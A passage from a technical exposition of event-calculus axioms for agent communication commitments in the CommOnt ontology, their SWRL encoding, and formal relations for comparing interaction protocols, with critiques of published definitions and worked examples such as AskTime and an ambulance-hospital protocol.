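A program that compares protocols by what holds at the end of a conversation needs axioms that specify which fluents each class of communicative act starts or stops. Berges and colleagues give such axioms for CommOnt's general classes, one for each fluent in the last two columns of this table:

| Message | Initiates | Terminates |
|---|---|---|
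| `Request(s, r, P)` | `CC(r, s, accept(r, s, P), P)` | None |
| `Accept(s, r, P)` | `accept(s, r, P)` | None |
| `Reject(s, r, P)` | `Rejection(s, r, P)` | None |
| `Assertive(s, r, P)` | `P` | None |
| `Commissive(s, r, Q, P)` | `CC(s, r, Q, P)` | None |
| `Responsive(s, r, P, Req)` | `P` | `C(s, r, Req)` and `CC(s, r, accept(s, r, Req), Req)` |

Here s is the sender, r is the receiver and P is the content. Req is the content of the request that a responsive answers.

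A request creates a commitment that depends on the receiver's acceptance, while an acceptance or a rejection only makes it true that the sender has accepted or rejected. An assertive makes its content hold, and so does an inform, because Inform is a subclass of Assertive. A responsive also makes its content hold, and it ends the sender's commitment to do what the other agent requested. In 2008 a responsive ended only an unconditional commitment. A later axiom lets it end a conditional commitment too, which covers stations that answer without accepting first.

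Two rules describe how commitments change. The notation e(x) means an event that x causes.

```
Rule 1
Terminates(e(x), C(x, y, p), t)
    ← Initiates(e(x), p, t) ∧ Happens(e(x), t) ∧ HoldsAt(C(x, y, p), t)

Rule 2
Initiates(e(y), C(x, y, p), t)
    ← Initiates(e(y), q, t) ∧ Happens(e(y), t) ∧ HoldsAt(CC(x, y, q, p), t)
Terminates(e(y), CC(x, y, q, p), t)
    ← (the same three conditions)
```

Rules 1 and 2 are Yolum and Singh's Axioms 8 and 9, except that the debtor must be the one who fulfils the commitment in Rule 1, and the creditor must be the one who brings about the condition in Rule 2.

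### Effects that subclasses inherit

The axioms refer only to general classes of message because more specific messages inherit the effects of those classes. FIPA's `agree` is a subclass of Accept, so sending an `agree` message initiates the acceptance fluent even though no axiom refers to `agree`. A new message type inherits the right effects once its supplier places it correctly in the ontology.

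A message that belongs to two classes has the effects of both. In an emergency protocol from Berges and colleagues, a nurse in an ambulance asks a hospital for help and identifies herself in the same message, whose class is a subclass of both Request and Inform. With h for the hospital and n for the nurse, two fluents hold afterwards:

```
CC(h, n, accept(h, n, HelpGive), HelpGive)
IDInfo
```

To produce only these two fluents, a program has to pair each force with the right content. The message has two contents, and both axioms apply to any content P, so applying them mechanically would produce two more fluents. The hospital would be conditionally committed to supplying the nurse's identity, and HelpGive would hold before anybody had helped. A designer can prevent this by restricting the Request axiom to commands and the Assertive axiom to propositions, both of which are already classes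 in CommOnt.

Inheritance can add effects but not remove them, so a designer who wants a "rumour" message that doesn't make its content hold cannot define it as a kind of inform. Inquiry is a subclass of Directive but not of Request, so the Request axiom creates no conditional commitments for questions classified only as inquiries, though a designer might expect it to.

### Rules in SWRL and deletions in Java

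An OWL reasoner cannot process event calculus axioms directly. Berges and colleagues therefore encode them in the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL), which adds if-then rules to OWL DL. The predicates in these rules have one argument, for membership of a class, or two, for a property, so `Request(s, r, P)` does not fit. The solution is reification, which here means treating the message as an individual x and attaching its sender, receiver and content as properties. The axiom for requests becomes this rule:

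```
Request(x) ∧ hasContent(x, p) ∧ hasReceiver(x, r) ∧ hasSender(x, s)
  ∧ isConditionedTo(c, a) ∧ hasCommit(x, c)
→ hasCreditor(c, s) ∧ hasDebtor(c, r) ∧ hasCondition(c, p) ∧ initiates(x, c)
  ∧ Acceptance(a) ∧ hasObject(a, p) ∧ hasAddressee(a, s) ∧ hasSignatory(a, r)
```

The conditional commitment is c, and a is the acceptance on which it depends. The property names are confusing because `hasCondition` points to what the debtor will owe, while `isConditionedTo` points to the condition. Both c and a appear to the left of the arrow because a SWRL rule can describe individuals but cannot create them. Some other component must therefore supply a blank commitment and a blank acceptance for every request before the rule runs. The first term, `Request(x)`, also matches members of any subclass of request, since the reasoner infers that they are requests.

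Two more rules carry fluents through the protocol. In these, l is the message and f is a fluent:

```
Attachment:    Transition(t) ∧ hasNextState(t, s′) ∧ hasCommAct(t, l)
                 ∧ initiates(l, f)  →  hasFluent(s′, f)

Transmission:  hasFluent(s, f) ∧ hasTransition(s, t) ∧ hasNextState(t, s′)
                 →  hasFluent(s′, f)
```

The attachment rule adds the fluents that the message initiates to the next state. The transmission rule is meant to copy only the fluents that the message leaves unchanged, but as written it copies all of them. The natural correction would be to add "unless the message terminates the fluent", but SWRL cannot express this condition because it does not treat missing information as false. SWRL rules also cannot withdraw a conclusion.

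Berges and colleagues therefore delete terminated fluents with program code, using the OWL API, a Java library for editing ontologies. If a terminated fluent is still recorded at the previous state when the reasoner runs again, the transmission rule will copy it forward again, so the program has to work through the protocol one transition at a time or remember what it has deleted. Two suppliers could also share the same ontology and rules and still get different final fluents because they wrote different deletion code. An event calculus program in a logic programming language such as Prolog avoids this problem because Prolog can express "unless".

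### AskTime, state by state

The three message classes of the AskTime protocol, TimeRequest, TimeAccept and TimeInform, are subclasses of Request, Accept and Responsive. TimeReq is the content of the request and TimeInfo is the content of the answer. Berges and colleagues start with no fluents and derive the following:

| State | Message just sent | Fluents that hold |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | None | None |
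| s1 | TimeRequest, from A to B | CC(B, A, accept(B, A, TimeReq), TimeReq) |
| s2 | TimeAccept, from B to A | accept(B, A, TimeReq) and C(B, A, TimeReq) |
| s3 | TimeInform, from B to A | accept(B, A, TimeReq) and TimeInfo |

The request conditionally commits B to giving the time. The acceptance satisfies the condition, and by Rule 2 an unconditional commitment replaces the conditional one. The answer then makes TimeInfo hold and ends B's commitment.

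Rule 1 cannot end this commitment, because B is committed to TimeReq, the action that A requested, and the answer initiates a different fluent, TimeInfo. Responsives therefore have their own Terminates axioms, which use Req to connect an answer to its request.

The acceptance still holds at the end because no axiom terminates it. If B had given the time without accepting first, only TimeInfo would hold. In Fornara and Colombetti's language, both conversations would leave the request fulfilled.

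The SWRL version of the responsive axioms does not quite support this derivation:

```
Responsive(x) ∧ hasContent(x, p) ∧ inReplyTo(x, q) ∧ initiates(q, f)
→ terminates(x, f) ∧ initiates(x, p)
```

This rule terminates whatever the request initiated. In AskTime, the request initiated the conditional commitment, which no longer holds by s2. The rule doesn't affect B's unconditional commitment, which came from TimeAccept, so B ends the conversation still committed to giving the time even though it has just done so. Berges and colleagues' 2008 paper includes an axiom that bars unconditional commitments from final states, so the reasoner would at least report a contradiction.

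The same rule can also delete too much. When the hospital replies to the nurse, the rule terminates both fluents that her message initiated, including her identity, which Berges and colleagues keep until the end of the conversation. A better rule would find the commitment by its debtor, creditor and content:

```
Responsive(x) ∧ hasSender(x, s) ∧ hasReceiver(x, r)
  ∧ inReplyTo(x, q) ∧ hasContent(q, p)
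  ∧ hasDebtor(c, s) ∧ hasCreditor(c, r) ∧ hasCondition(c, p)
→ terminates(x, c)
```

This works for conditional and unconditional commitments alike, because both use `hasCondition` for what the debtor owes.

### Who has to bring about the condition

The step from s1 to s2 has a separate problem because Rule 2 applies only when the creditor brings about the condition. Here A is the creditor and B is the debtor of the conditional commitment, but the condition is B's acceptance, which only B can bring about. If the program follows the rule exactly, s2 contains the acceptance and the old conditional commitment, but no unconditional commitment by B to give the time.

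In the later version of the axioms, the error does not change the final fluents at s3, because TimeInform also ends a conditional commitment. The error matters if B accepts and then never answers, since B should be in breach but has no unconditional commitment to violate. With the 2008 axioms, the conditional commitment would also still hold at s3.

The restriction to creditors makes sense for offers. When a merchant promises a receipt in return for payment, the customer is both the creditor and the one who pays. When an agent proposes to do something if another agent accepts, the other agent is again the creditor. Rule 2 therefore works for the kind of acceptance that FIPA calls `accept-proposal`, but not for the kind it calls `agree`.

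Yolum and Singh's Axiom 9 has no such restriction. Replacing Rule 2 with it fixes AskTime and also covers cases where a bank pays on the customer's behalf.

The repair causes a new difficulty for a station that accepts and reports in a single message. As an acceptance, the message now creates the station's commitment to report, and as a responsive it terminates the same commitment at the same moment. In Shanahan's simple event calculus, only a later event can clip a fluent, so the commitment survives and the station owes a reading that it has just sent. One more condition, on the last line below, prevents this:

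```
Initiates(e, C(x, y, p), t)
    ← HoldsAt(CC(x, y, q, p), t) ∧ Happens(e, t) ∧ Initiates(e, q, t)
      ∧ ¬Terminates(e, C(x, y, p), t)
```

A Java program gets the same result if it always adds new fluents before it deletes terminated ones.

### A debtor who has not agreed

The Request axiom makes the receiver a debtor even though only the sender has acted. This breaks Yolum and Singh's rule that only the debtor may create a commitment. In practice it does little harm, because the commitment is conditional on the receiver's acceptance. For example, a stranger can send a plum grower any number of requests for free plums, but the grower owes nothing until it accepts one.

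This conditional commitment is best read as a version of Fornara and Colombetti's precommitment without the time-out. If a station ignores a request, the commitment stays open indefinitely, so accepting the request a year later would still bind the station to answer a client that has probably lost interest. Even if the station accepts promptly, it has no deadline for sending the reading. Deadlines require metric time, and *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2012) proposes new axioms for operations on commitments that accommodate it.

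The axiom can still mislead an auditor who lists an agent's conditional commitments, because the list will mix offers that the agent made with requests that it merely received. A designer could instead record the request as a fact and let the acceptance create the commitment:

```
Initiates(Request(s, r, P), requested(s, r, P), t)
Initiates(Accept(r, s, P), C(r, s, P), t) ← HoldsAt(requested(s, r, P), t)
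```

Now only the debtor's own message creates a commitment, and requests no longer depend on Rule 2. The designer also needs axioms that terminate `requested` once the receiver has answered. The drawback is that requests and proposals are no longer treated the same way, since accepting a proposal would still work through a conditional commitment.

Repeated requests can also cause problems. Suppose A asks B for the time again an hour later. B's first acceptance still holds, so a program that only checks whether `accept(B, A, TimeReq)` is true will treat the new request as already accepted. Rule 2 and Axiom 9 avoid this mistake because they require an event that initiates the acceptance. Giving each request's content its own identifier is safer still, since the two acceptances are then different fluents.

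### Facts that hold because somebody stated them

The Assertive axiom is the hardest to accept as written. If a station informs a client that it is raining, the fluent `raining` starts to hold, even if the station's sensor is broken. If a second station then reports that it is dry, `dry` holds as well, and nothing terminates `raining`.

Together with the rules for commitments, the axiom lets agents discharge commitments just by announcing that they have done so. Suppose a merchant has promised a receipt in return for payment, CC(mer, cus, paid, receipt). The customer sends an inform with the content `paid`, and by the Assertive axiom `paid` now holds. The customer is the creditor, so even the unrepaired Rule 2 applies, and the merchant is now committed to providing a receipt. The merchant replies with an inform whose content is `receipt`, which makes `receipt` hold and, by Rule 1, ends the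 commitment. The sale is then complete under the axioms, although no money or receipt has changed hands.

The axiom makes much more sense if P means "s has stated P". Bagüés and colleagues come close to this reading in their appointment protocol, where each proposition has an owner, the sender of the message that contains it. If the owner puts forward a new proposition of the same class in a later round of counter-offers, the earlier one ceases to hold. That is a sensible way to track each agent's current position, but not to track facts, which don't lapse because somebody has changed their mind. A designer can make the reading explicit:

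```
Initiates(Assertive(s, r, P), stated(s, r, P), t)
```

A responsive needs the same change. The two stations can now disagree without both being right, and announcing a payment no longer counts as paying. A payment message or an outside source, such as Fornara and Colombetti's notifier, has to initiate the fluent `paid`. AskTime still works. It ends with `stated(B, A, TimeInfo)`, and B's commitment still ends because the Terminates axiom for responsives doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

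Even with this repair, no agent is answerable for a false statement. Singh's semantics committed the sender of an inform to the truth of its content. Berges and colleagues adopt his social approach, but their Assertive axiom creates no commitment, so a station that lies about the rain violates no commitment. A designer could add a commitment to the truth of the content, but in Fornara and Colombetti's language this made a forecast and a promise the same operation. CommOnt would still put them in different classes, but their effects would be the same.

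### Requests that survive a rejection

Berges and colleagues list three fluents that hold after the hospital rejects the nurse's request for help: the nurse's identity, the rejection, and the hospital's conditional commitment to help if it accepts. The conditional commitment remains because the Reject axiom initiates a fluent but terminates none.

The 2008 restriction on final states does not rule this out either, because it excludes members of the class Commitment, and Berges and colleagues define ConditionalCommitment as a separate kind of fluent. A conditional commitment has every property required of a commitment, but the reasoner does not infer that it is one because the axioms use ⊑.

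There is a reasonable interpretation of the leftover commitment. Rejecting a request doesn't withdraw it, and the nurse presumably still wants help. If the hospital finds a free bed ten minutes later, it could accept after all and would then be bound. But the protocol has already reached a final state, so it has no place for a late acceptance. An additional axiom closes the matter:

```
Terminates(Reject(s, r, P), CC(s, r, accept(s, r, P), P), t)
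```

This has the same effect as a rejection in Fornara and Colombetti's language, which cancels the precommitment. The axiom should not also terminate C(s, r, P), because an agent that had accepted could then escape its obligation by sending a rejection.

The sender of a request needs a way to end it too. In the appointment protocol of Bagüés and colleagues, the doctor's agent can decline a change of date and the patient's agent can withdraw its request, but they don't give either act an effect axiom. Declining could have the same effects as rejecting. Withdrawing is different because the agent that withdraws is the creditor, who may release the debtor even after an acceptance:

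```
Terminates(Withdraw(s, r, P), CC(r, s, accept(r, s, P), P), t)
Terminates(Withdraw(s, r, P), C(r, s, P), t)
```

### Replies that discharge a debt without paying it

The Terminates axioms apply to every responsive, so a responsive terminates the sender's commitment whatever its content, even if that content is "I don't know". In AskTime, the class definitions provide some protection, since a TimeInform must contain TimeInfo and B cannot use one to send only unrelated information.

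This matters more when an agent has requested an action. Suppose agent j has agreed to deliver a box, the van breaks down, and j sends FIPA's `failure`. A developer might well classify `failure` as a responsive, because it is sent in reply to a request. By the axiom, j's commitment to deliver then ends, so the records show no broken promise.

The axiom is reasonable if it ends only a commitment to answer. In the emergency protocol, the nurse asks whether the hospital can send a helicopter, and the hospital's reply initiates the same fluent whether the answer is yes or no, so either answer discharges the commitment to reply. For a commitment to deliver a box, a designer should rely on Rule 1, which requires the debtor to bring about what it promised. This works only if the Assertive axiom has the "stated" reading, since otherwise j could discharge the commitment by announcing that it had delivered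 the box.

For requests for information, a further condition can exclude irrelevant replies:

```
Terminates(Responsive(s, r, P, Req), C(s, r, Req), t) ← Answers(P, Req)
```

The axiom for conditional commitments needs the same condition. The designer defines `Answers` by class, so that any TimeInfo answers a TimeReq and "I don't know" does not. A narrower definition of TimeInfo could also exclude impossible values, such as 25 o'clock. A plausible but wrong time would still discharge the commitment, and A would need an independent source for the time to detect the error.

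## How two protocols are compared by their effects

To compare two protocols by their effects, designers must first decide which states matter. A station that accepts and reports in one message can match a station that uses two messages if only the final state counts, but they differ if every state along the way counts.

### Comparing every state

In *An Algebra for Commitment Protocols* (2007), Mallya and Singh compared protocols by taking every state of a conversation into account. They wanted designers to build new protocols by refining and combining old ones whose properties they already understood. Each state has a label listing the propositions that hold there, including open commitments. A run is the sequence of states that one conversation passes through.

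To compare runs, a program needs to know when two states count as alike. A state-similarity function gives, for each state, the set of states similar to it. The resulting relation must be reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Mallya and Singh define three such functions:

- Under identity similarity, ι, two states are similar if exactly the same propositions hold in both.
- Under creditor similarity, σ, they are similar if every agent is owed the same things in both, whoever owes them.
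- Under role-and-commitment similarity, α, the designer picks a set of roles and a set of propositions. Two states are similar if they agree on those propositions and on the commitments among those roles.

(The paper's explanation of σ describes the creditor as immaterial. This must be a slip, because σ ignores delegation, which changes the debtor.)

The example is an online bookstore. In the basic purchase, a customer asks for a price, receives a quote and accepts it, the store delivers the book, and the customer pays. In one variant, the customer then returns the book for a refund. In another, the customer delegates the payment to a bank, so for a while the bank owes the store the money.

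One run subsumes another if it contains a state similar to each of the other's states, in the same order. Longer runs therefore subsume shorter ones. Under ι, both the refund run and the bank run subsume the plain purchase, which subsumes neither of them. Under σ, the state in which the bank owes the money is similar to the preceding state, in which the customer owes it. Mallya and Singh don't allow consecutive similar states, so these two merge into one, and the bank run and the plain purchase subsume each other.

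The published formula for this relation is weaker than the description in words, because it checks the order of states only in pairs. For example, a run through states b, a, c, b subsumes a run through a, b, c under the formula, because somewhere in it a comes before b, b comes before c, and a comes before c. But the run never passes through a, b and c in that order. Requiring a single order-preserving mapping for the whole run, which is how the description reads, fixes this.

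Mallya and Singh treat a protocol as a list of the minimum states that a conversation must contain, so a protocol allows every run that subsumes one of its basic runs. Protocol X subsumes protocol Y if every run that Y allows subsumes some run that X allows. This reverses the direction of subsumption between runs. The plain purchase protocol subsumes the refund protocol, since every purchase with a refund is still a purchase. Two protocols are equivalent if every run that either allows has a similar run in the other, with the same number of states.

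The algebra has two operations, merge and choice. The merge of two protocols allows the runs that subsume a run from each, and the choice between them allows the runs that subsume a run from either. Merge and choice behave like the intersection and union of sets. For example, merging the plain purchase with a protocol for paying through a bank allows the bank run, along with every other way of interleaving the two protocols. When the store merges in a shipping protocol, the shipper may start work before the customer has asked for a price, so designers have to add constraints on the order of steps.

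The comparison is strict enough to distinguish AskTime from a variant in which B accepts and answers in one message. AskTime's run passes through a state in which B has accepted but still owes the time, and the variant's run does not. The longer run subsumes the shorter one, but not the other way round, so the two protocols are not equivalent under ι or σ.

Berges and colleagues objected in 2008 that Mallya and Singh didn't explain how to compute these relations, and Mallya and Singh had left tools for future work. A program can't compare every run individually, because even a protocol with one basic run allows infinitely many runs. However, run subsumption is transitive if a single mapping covers the whole run, so the program only needs to check that every basic run of Y subsumes some basic run of X. This check is finite for protocols without cycles. A larger gap is that Mallya and Singh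 assume the agents share a vocabulary of propositions, so their comparison cannot relate a fluent from one supplier to a more general fluent from another, as an ontology of fluents can.

### Fluents in order of time

In 2008 Berges and colleagues compared only what remains at the end. They defined a protocol trace as the sequence of fluents that hold at a final state, sorted by the time at which each one started. For AskTime, the trace is this:

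```
[(accept(B, A, TimeReq), t2), (TimeInfo, t4)]
```

B's commitment started at t3 but no longer holds, so it does not appear. With T(X) for the set of all traces that protocol X can produce, the definitions are these:

| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| X is equivalent to Y | T(X) = T(Y) |
| X is a restriction of Y | T(X) ⊂ T(Y) |
| Trace t specialises trace s, written t ≪ s | t(i) ⊑ s(i) at every position i |
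| X is a specialised restriction of Y | Every trace in T(X) specialises some trace in T(Y) |
| X is a specialised equivalent of Y | The same, and every trace in T(Y) also has a trace in T(X) that specialises it |

A designer typically creates a restriction by removing some options from a general protocol. Specialisation covers systems that use their own narrower classes of message and content.

Berges and colleagues intended two protocols to be equivalent when they produce the same effects in the same relative order. Taken literally, T(X) = T(Y) also requires the effects to occur at the same times. If B accepts and answers in one message, both fluents start at once, so their times differ from those in AskTime and neither starts first. A program can treat these protocols as equivalent only if it ignores the exact times and has a rule for ties.

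Sometimes order should not matter. In their example, a general protocol P1 lets agent A ask agent B for a patient's temperature and then for the pulse. In Aingeru's own protocol, P2, A asks for the pulse first. Every message class in P2 is a subclass of the corresponding class in P1, and the same goes for the contents. The traces, without times, are these:

| Position | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept(B, A, TempReq) | accept(B, A, A-PulseReq) |
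| 2 | TempInfo | A-PulseInfo |
| 3 | accept(B, A, PulseReq) | accept(B, A, A-TempReq) |
| 4 | PulseInfo | A-TempInfo |

P2's trace does not specialise P1's because, at the first position, accepting a request for the pulse is not a special case of accepting a request for the temperature. This difference would not matter to a doctor who wants both readings.

Berges and colleagues therefore added "shallow" versions of the relations, which ignore times and treat each trace as a multiset, an unordered collection that counts repeats. One multiset is a shallow specialisation of another if some map sends each of its fluents to an equal or more general fluent in the other. Here the map sends A-PulseInfo to PulseInfo, A-TempInfo to TempInfo, and each acceptance to its counterpart. Berges and colleagues conclude that P1 and P2 are "shallow-specialized-equivalent". Despite its name, this relation is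 not symmetric. P2 specialises P1 but not the reverse, because an ordinary temperature reading need not meet Aingeru's narrower definition.

The definition of the map is too permissive because the map does not have to be one-to-one or reach every fluent on the other side. Suppose a third protocol covers only the temperature. Both of its fluents have counterparts in P1's trace, so by the definition it is a shallow specialised equivalent of P1, even though the doctor never learns the pulse. A protocol that leaves no fluents would also qualify.

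### Matching branches one to one

The 2011 journal version by Berges and colleagues corrects this by requiring bijections, which are one-to-one matchings that leave nothing unmatched on either side. It also drops time order, so a trace is the set of fluents that hold at the end of a branch.

Ω(X) denotes the set of branches of protocol X, and T(A) now denotes the final fluents of a single branch A. The most specific concept of a fluent t, written msc(t), is the narrowest class in the ontology that t belongs to. Two operations cut branches up. Prune[B/sk] keeps the part of branch B up to state sk, and ChangeInit[B/sk] keeps the part from sk onwards. Berges and colleagues define these relations between branches:

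```
A =b B     there is a bijection φ: T(A) → T(B) such that
           msc(t) ≡ msc(φ(t)) for every t in T(A)
A ≪b B     the same, with ⊑ in place of ≡

A =pre B   A =b Prune[B/sk] for some state sk of B
A =suf B   A =b ChangeInit[B/sk] for some state sk of B
A =inf B   A =pre ChangeInit[B/sk] for some state sk of B
A =c B     Prune[A/sk] =pre B and ChangeInit[A/sk] =suf B
           for some state sk of A
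```

Each positional relation also has a specialised form, which uses ≪ in place of =.

For protocol X to be related to protocol Y, there must be a bijection between their branches in which each branch A of X has the required relation to its partner B in Y. In the table's examples, a client in Y asks a weather station for the temperature, humidity and air pressure, in that order, and gets all three.

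| Relation | Symbol | Condition on partners | Example of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | `X[E]Y` | A =b B | The client asks for the same readings, in any order |
| Specialization | `X[Z]Y` | A ≪b B | Each reading belongs to a narrower class, such as temperature in Celsius |
| Restriction | `X[R]Y` | A =b B, but some branches of Y have no partner | The station cannot refuse, although a further branch of Y lets it |
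| Prefix | `X[P]Y` | A =pre B | The client asks only for the temperature |
| Suffix | `X[S]Y` | A =suf B | The client asks only for the pressure |
| Infix | `X[I]Y` | A =inf B | The client asks only for the humidity |
| Complement to infix | `X[C]Y` | A =c B | The client asks for the temperature and the pressure |

A complement to infix is what remains of a branch after removing a middle part. The formula does not guarantee this, because it lets the two remaining parts overlap. If the client asks for temperature and humidity, and then for humidity and pressure, the first two requests match a prefix of Y and the last two match a suffix. This branch counts as a complement to infix although it omits nothing and is longer than Y. The definition also needs to require that the prefix ends no later than the suffix begins.

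The definition of suffix does not specify which fluents hold at the new initial state. If all the fluents from the earlier part still hold, the suffix always ends with the same fluents as the whole branch, and the relation adds nothing to equivalence. The examples above assume that the suffix starts with no fluents. Under that assumption, a protocol in which B answers a request for the time without first accepting it is a suffix of AskTime, because both this protocol and the last message of AskTime alone leave only TimeInfo. Its message sequence is not a suffix of AskTime's, because it starts with the request but omits the acceptance.

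Bagüés and colleagues had earlier defined prefix, suffix and infix by the structure of the protocols. To test for a prefix, their program marks some states of a protocol as final, deletes some transitions, and has an OWL reasoner check whether the result is equivalent to the other protocol. This test takes the order of messages into account, but it still fails to match two protocols when one combines messages that the other sends separately.

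The journal definition is stricter in one respect than the shallow definition of 2008, because it counts branches. Suppose a station may either accept and then report, or do both in one message. Its protocol has two branches that leave the same fluents. A client's protocol has only the separate messages, so it has one branch. By the shallow definition, the protocols are equivalent, because a set lists each distinct trace only once. By the journal definition, the client's protocol is a restriction of the station's, even though the station's extra branch has no new effect. The journal definition is useful if a designer wants to know how many ways there are to reach a result, but unhelpful if only the results matter.

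### From branches to a score

The program that Berges and colleagues describe finds these relations in three steps. It first splits each protocol into branches. It starts from the initial state and extends each partial branch by every transition that leaves its last state, until the branch reaches a final state. This always ends if the protocol has no cycles, but it may be slow. If a protocol has 20 successive points at which an agent chooses between two messages, and both choices lead to the same next state, it has 2^20 branches, more than a million. Berges and colleagues call the mechanism efficient in their abstract, which is fair for protocols of the size that people draw by hand.

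The program then simulates each branch, applies the effect axioms and records the final fluents.

In the third step, the program compares every branch of one protocol with every branch of the other. A reasoner sorts each pair of fluents into one of four cases: the fluents are equivalent, the one from the first protocol is more general, the one from the second is more general, or neither class contains the other. A pair of branches is feasible if every fluent in at least one of the traces is comparable to some fluent in the other. The program discards infeasible pairs because each relation it tests for requires every fluent in at least one trace to have a counterpart in the other.

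Each feasible pair gets four numbers:

- x0 is the number of pairs of equivalent fluents.
- x1 is the number of pairs in which the first protocol's fluent is more general.
- x2 is the number of pairs in which the second protocol's fluent is more general.
- x3 is the difference between the numbers of fluents in the two traces.

The similarity score lies between 0 and 1:

```
f(x0, x1, x2, x3) = (x0 + max(x1, x2)) / (x0 + x1 + x2 + x3)
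```

The numerator includes only the larger of x1 and x2, because one trace can specialise another only if it is not more general in any fluent. For example, if two traces have two fluents each, and each trace is more general in one of them, the score is 1/2.

The program next matches every branch of the protocol with fewer branches to a different feasible partner, choosing the matching with the highest total score. This is an assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs, and fast algorithms for it are well known.

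One of Berges and colleagues' examples has two small protocols. In the first, A asks for either the time or the temperature, and B accepts and then answers in a separate message. The second has three branches, in which A asks for the temperature, for the date and the time, or for the time alone. Suppose that every reply in the second protocol both accepts and answers. The scores are then these, with the first protocol's branches in the rows:

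| | Temperature | Date and time | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Infeasible | (2, 0, 0, 2), f = 0.5 | (2, 0, 0, 0), f = 1 |
| Temperature | (2, 0, 0, 0), f = 1 | Infeasible | Infeasible |

The request for the time could match either of two branches in the second protocol. Matching it with the time alone gives a total of 2, and matching it with the date and the time gives 1.5, so the program chooses the time alone. Each branch of the first protocol then has an equivalent in the second, which has one branch left over. The first protocol is therefore a restriction of the second, even though their message sequences differ.

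The score treats specialisation as generously as equivalence. Aingeru's protocol for vital signs scores (0, 4, 0, 0) against the general protocol, so f = 1, and an exact copy of the general protocol would score (4, 0, 0, 0), which also gives 1. When two matchings have the same total, a second function breaks the tie in favour of equivalence:

```
g(x0, x1, x2, x3) = x0 / (x0 + x1 + x2 + x3)
```

Two branches can get a perfect score even when no relation holds between them, because the program counts pairs of fluents and one fluent can belong to several pairs. Suppose one branch leaves a general vital-sign reading and an unpaid bill, and another leaves a temperature and a pulse. Both specific readings pair with the general one, so x1 = 2. The traces are the same size, so x3 = 0 and f = 1. But the bill has no counterpart, so there is no bijection and neither branch specialises the other. The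 score can help select branches to compare, but the program still has to test each pair of branches against the definitions.

### Combining the relations

The relations can be chained. For instance, `X[ZRP]Y` means that X is a specialization of a restriction of a prefix of Y. More exactly, there are protocols in between, each standing in one of the relations to the next. Berges and colleagues list six properties of such chains:

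1. Every relation except restriction is reflexive, so every protocol stands in it to itself.
2. Restriction is irreflexive, so no protocol is a restriction of itself.
3. All seven relations are transitive.
4. Restriction commutes with each of the others, so for example `[PR]` and `[RP]` are the same relation.
5. For prefix, suffix, infix and complement to infix, a specialization of a prefix is always a prefix of a specialization, and likewise for the other three, but the converse fails. The same holds with equivalence in place of specialization.
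6. Combining any two different relations out of prefix, suffix and infix gives an infix.

Irreflexivity has the shortest proof. Suppose X were a restriction of itself. Then there would be a bijection from Ω(X) to a proper subset of Ω(X). X has a finite number of branches, n, and a proper subset has at most n − 1. A bijection can exist only between finite sets of the same size, so X is not a restriction of itself.

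The proof depends on the ban on cycles. If two agents can haggle for any number of rounds, their protocol has infinitely many branches, one for each number of counter-offer rounds, including zero. If each round also removes the fluents of the round before, every branch that ends in a deal leaves the same class of fluents. Each branch can then be paired with the branch that has one more round. This pairing uses every branch on one side but omits the branch with no counter-offers on the other, so under the definition the haggling protocol is a restriction of itself.

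The published definition of ChangeInit excludes the original initial state, s0, so a suffix must drop at least one message and a protocol is not, in general, a suffix of itself. Allowing s0 as the initial state makes the suffix relation reflexive.

For the converse in property 5, Berges and colleagues give a counterexample with four fluents, where faa is a special case of fa, fbb is a special case of fb, and no other pair is comparable. Y produces the general fluents in one order, M produces the special ones in the opposite order, and X stops halfway through M:

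| Protocol | Fluents halfway | Fluents at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Y | fa | fa, fb |
| M | fbb | fbb, faa |
| X | None | fbb |

X is a prefix of M, and M specialises Y because order does not matter, so `X[PZ]Y` holds. For `X[ZP]Y` to hold, X would have to specialise some prefix of Y. The prefixes of Y leave either fa alone or both fa and fb. The fluent fbb is not a special case of fa, and a single fluent cannot match two, so X specialises neither prefix and `X[ZP]Y` does not hold.

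The vital-signs protocols have the same form. Y is the general protocol, which starts with the temperature. M is Aingeru's protocol, which starts with the pulse, and X is M cut off after the pulse. A system that has only X can begin a conversation as Aingeru's protocol does, but X is not a special case of how the general protocol begins.

The same idea also refutes part of property 3. In protocol M, an agent asks for the pulse and then the temperature. In Y, it asks for both in the opposite order, using the same classes. In X, it asks only for the pulse. X is a prefix of M. M and Y end with the same fluents, so M counts as a prefix of Y, taking all of Y as the opening part. If prefix were transitive, X would be a prefix of Y, but no opening part of Y yields only the pulse. The published proof assumes that every state in M has a corresponding state in Y, which Berges and colleagues introduce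 as "a small abuse of notation", but equivalent final fluents don't guarantee such a state. The same unsupported step, which contradicts property 5, appears in the proofs that prefix commutes with restriction and that a prefix of a suffix is an infix.

Going back to traces in time order would rule out this counterexample, but prefix still wouldn't be transitive. If AskTime is cut off after B accepts, the shortened protocol is a prefix of the full one. The full protocol leaves the same final fluents as a combined version in which B accepts and answers in one message. But the combined version has no state in which B has accepted and still owes the answer, so the shortened protocol isn't a prefix of it. A designer could make prefix transitive by also requiring the intermediate states to correspond, as Mallya and Singh do, but then the full and combined versions of AskTime would no longer be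 equivalent.

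## A worked comparison and what the method misses

Berges and colleagues try out their program on two protocols for a road accident. A nurse's agent in an ambulance asks a hospital's agent for help. The hospital either refuses, or agrees and then answers a question about a helicopter. P1 is the protocol of a public hospital, and P2 is that of a private hospital, which takes only insured patients:

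```
P1 (public)
(A, IdentifiedHelpReq, B)    nurse asks for help and identifies herself
(B, HelpReject, C)           hospital refuses
(B, HelpAcceptance, D)       hospital agrees and asks about the accident
(D, HelicopterReq, E)        nurse asks about a helicopter
(E, AccidentInform, F)       nurse describes the accident
(F, HelicopterInform, G)     hospital answers about the helicopter

P2 (private)
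(A, HelpReq, B)              nurse asks for help
(B, Identify, C)             nurse identifies herself
(C, HelpRefusal, D)          hospital refuses
(C, InsuranceReq, E)         hospital asks for insurance details
(E, InsuranceInform, F)      nurse gives them
(F, HelpRefusal, G)          hospital refuses after checking them
(F, HelpAgreement, H)        hospital agrees and asks about the accident
(H, AccidentManagement, I)   nurse describes the accident and asks
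                             about a helicopter
(I, HelicopterResponse, J)   hospital answers about the helicopter
```

P1 has two branches, ending in C and G, and P2 has three, ending in D, G and J. The protocols share no message types, and getting help takes five messages in P1 and seven in P2.

### What each branch leaves

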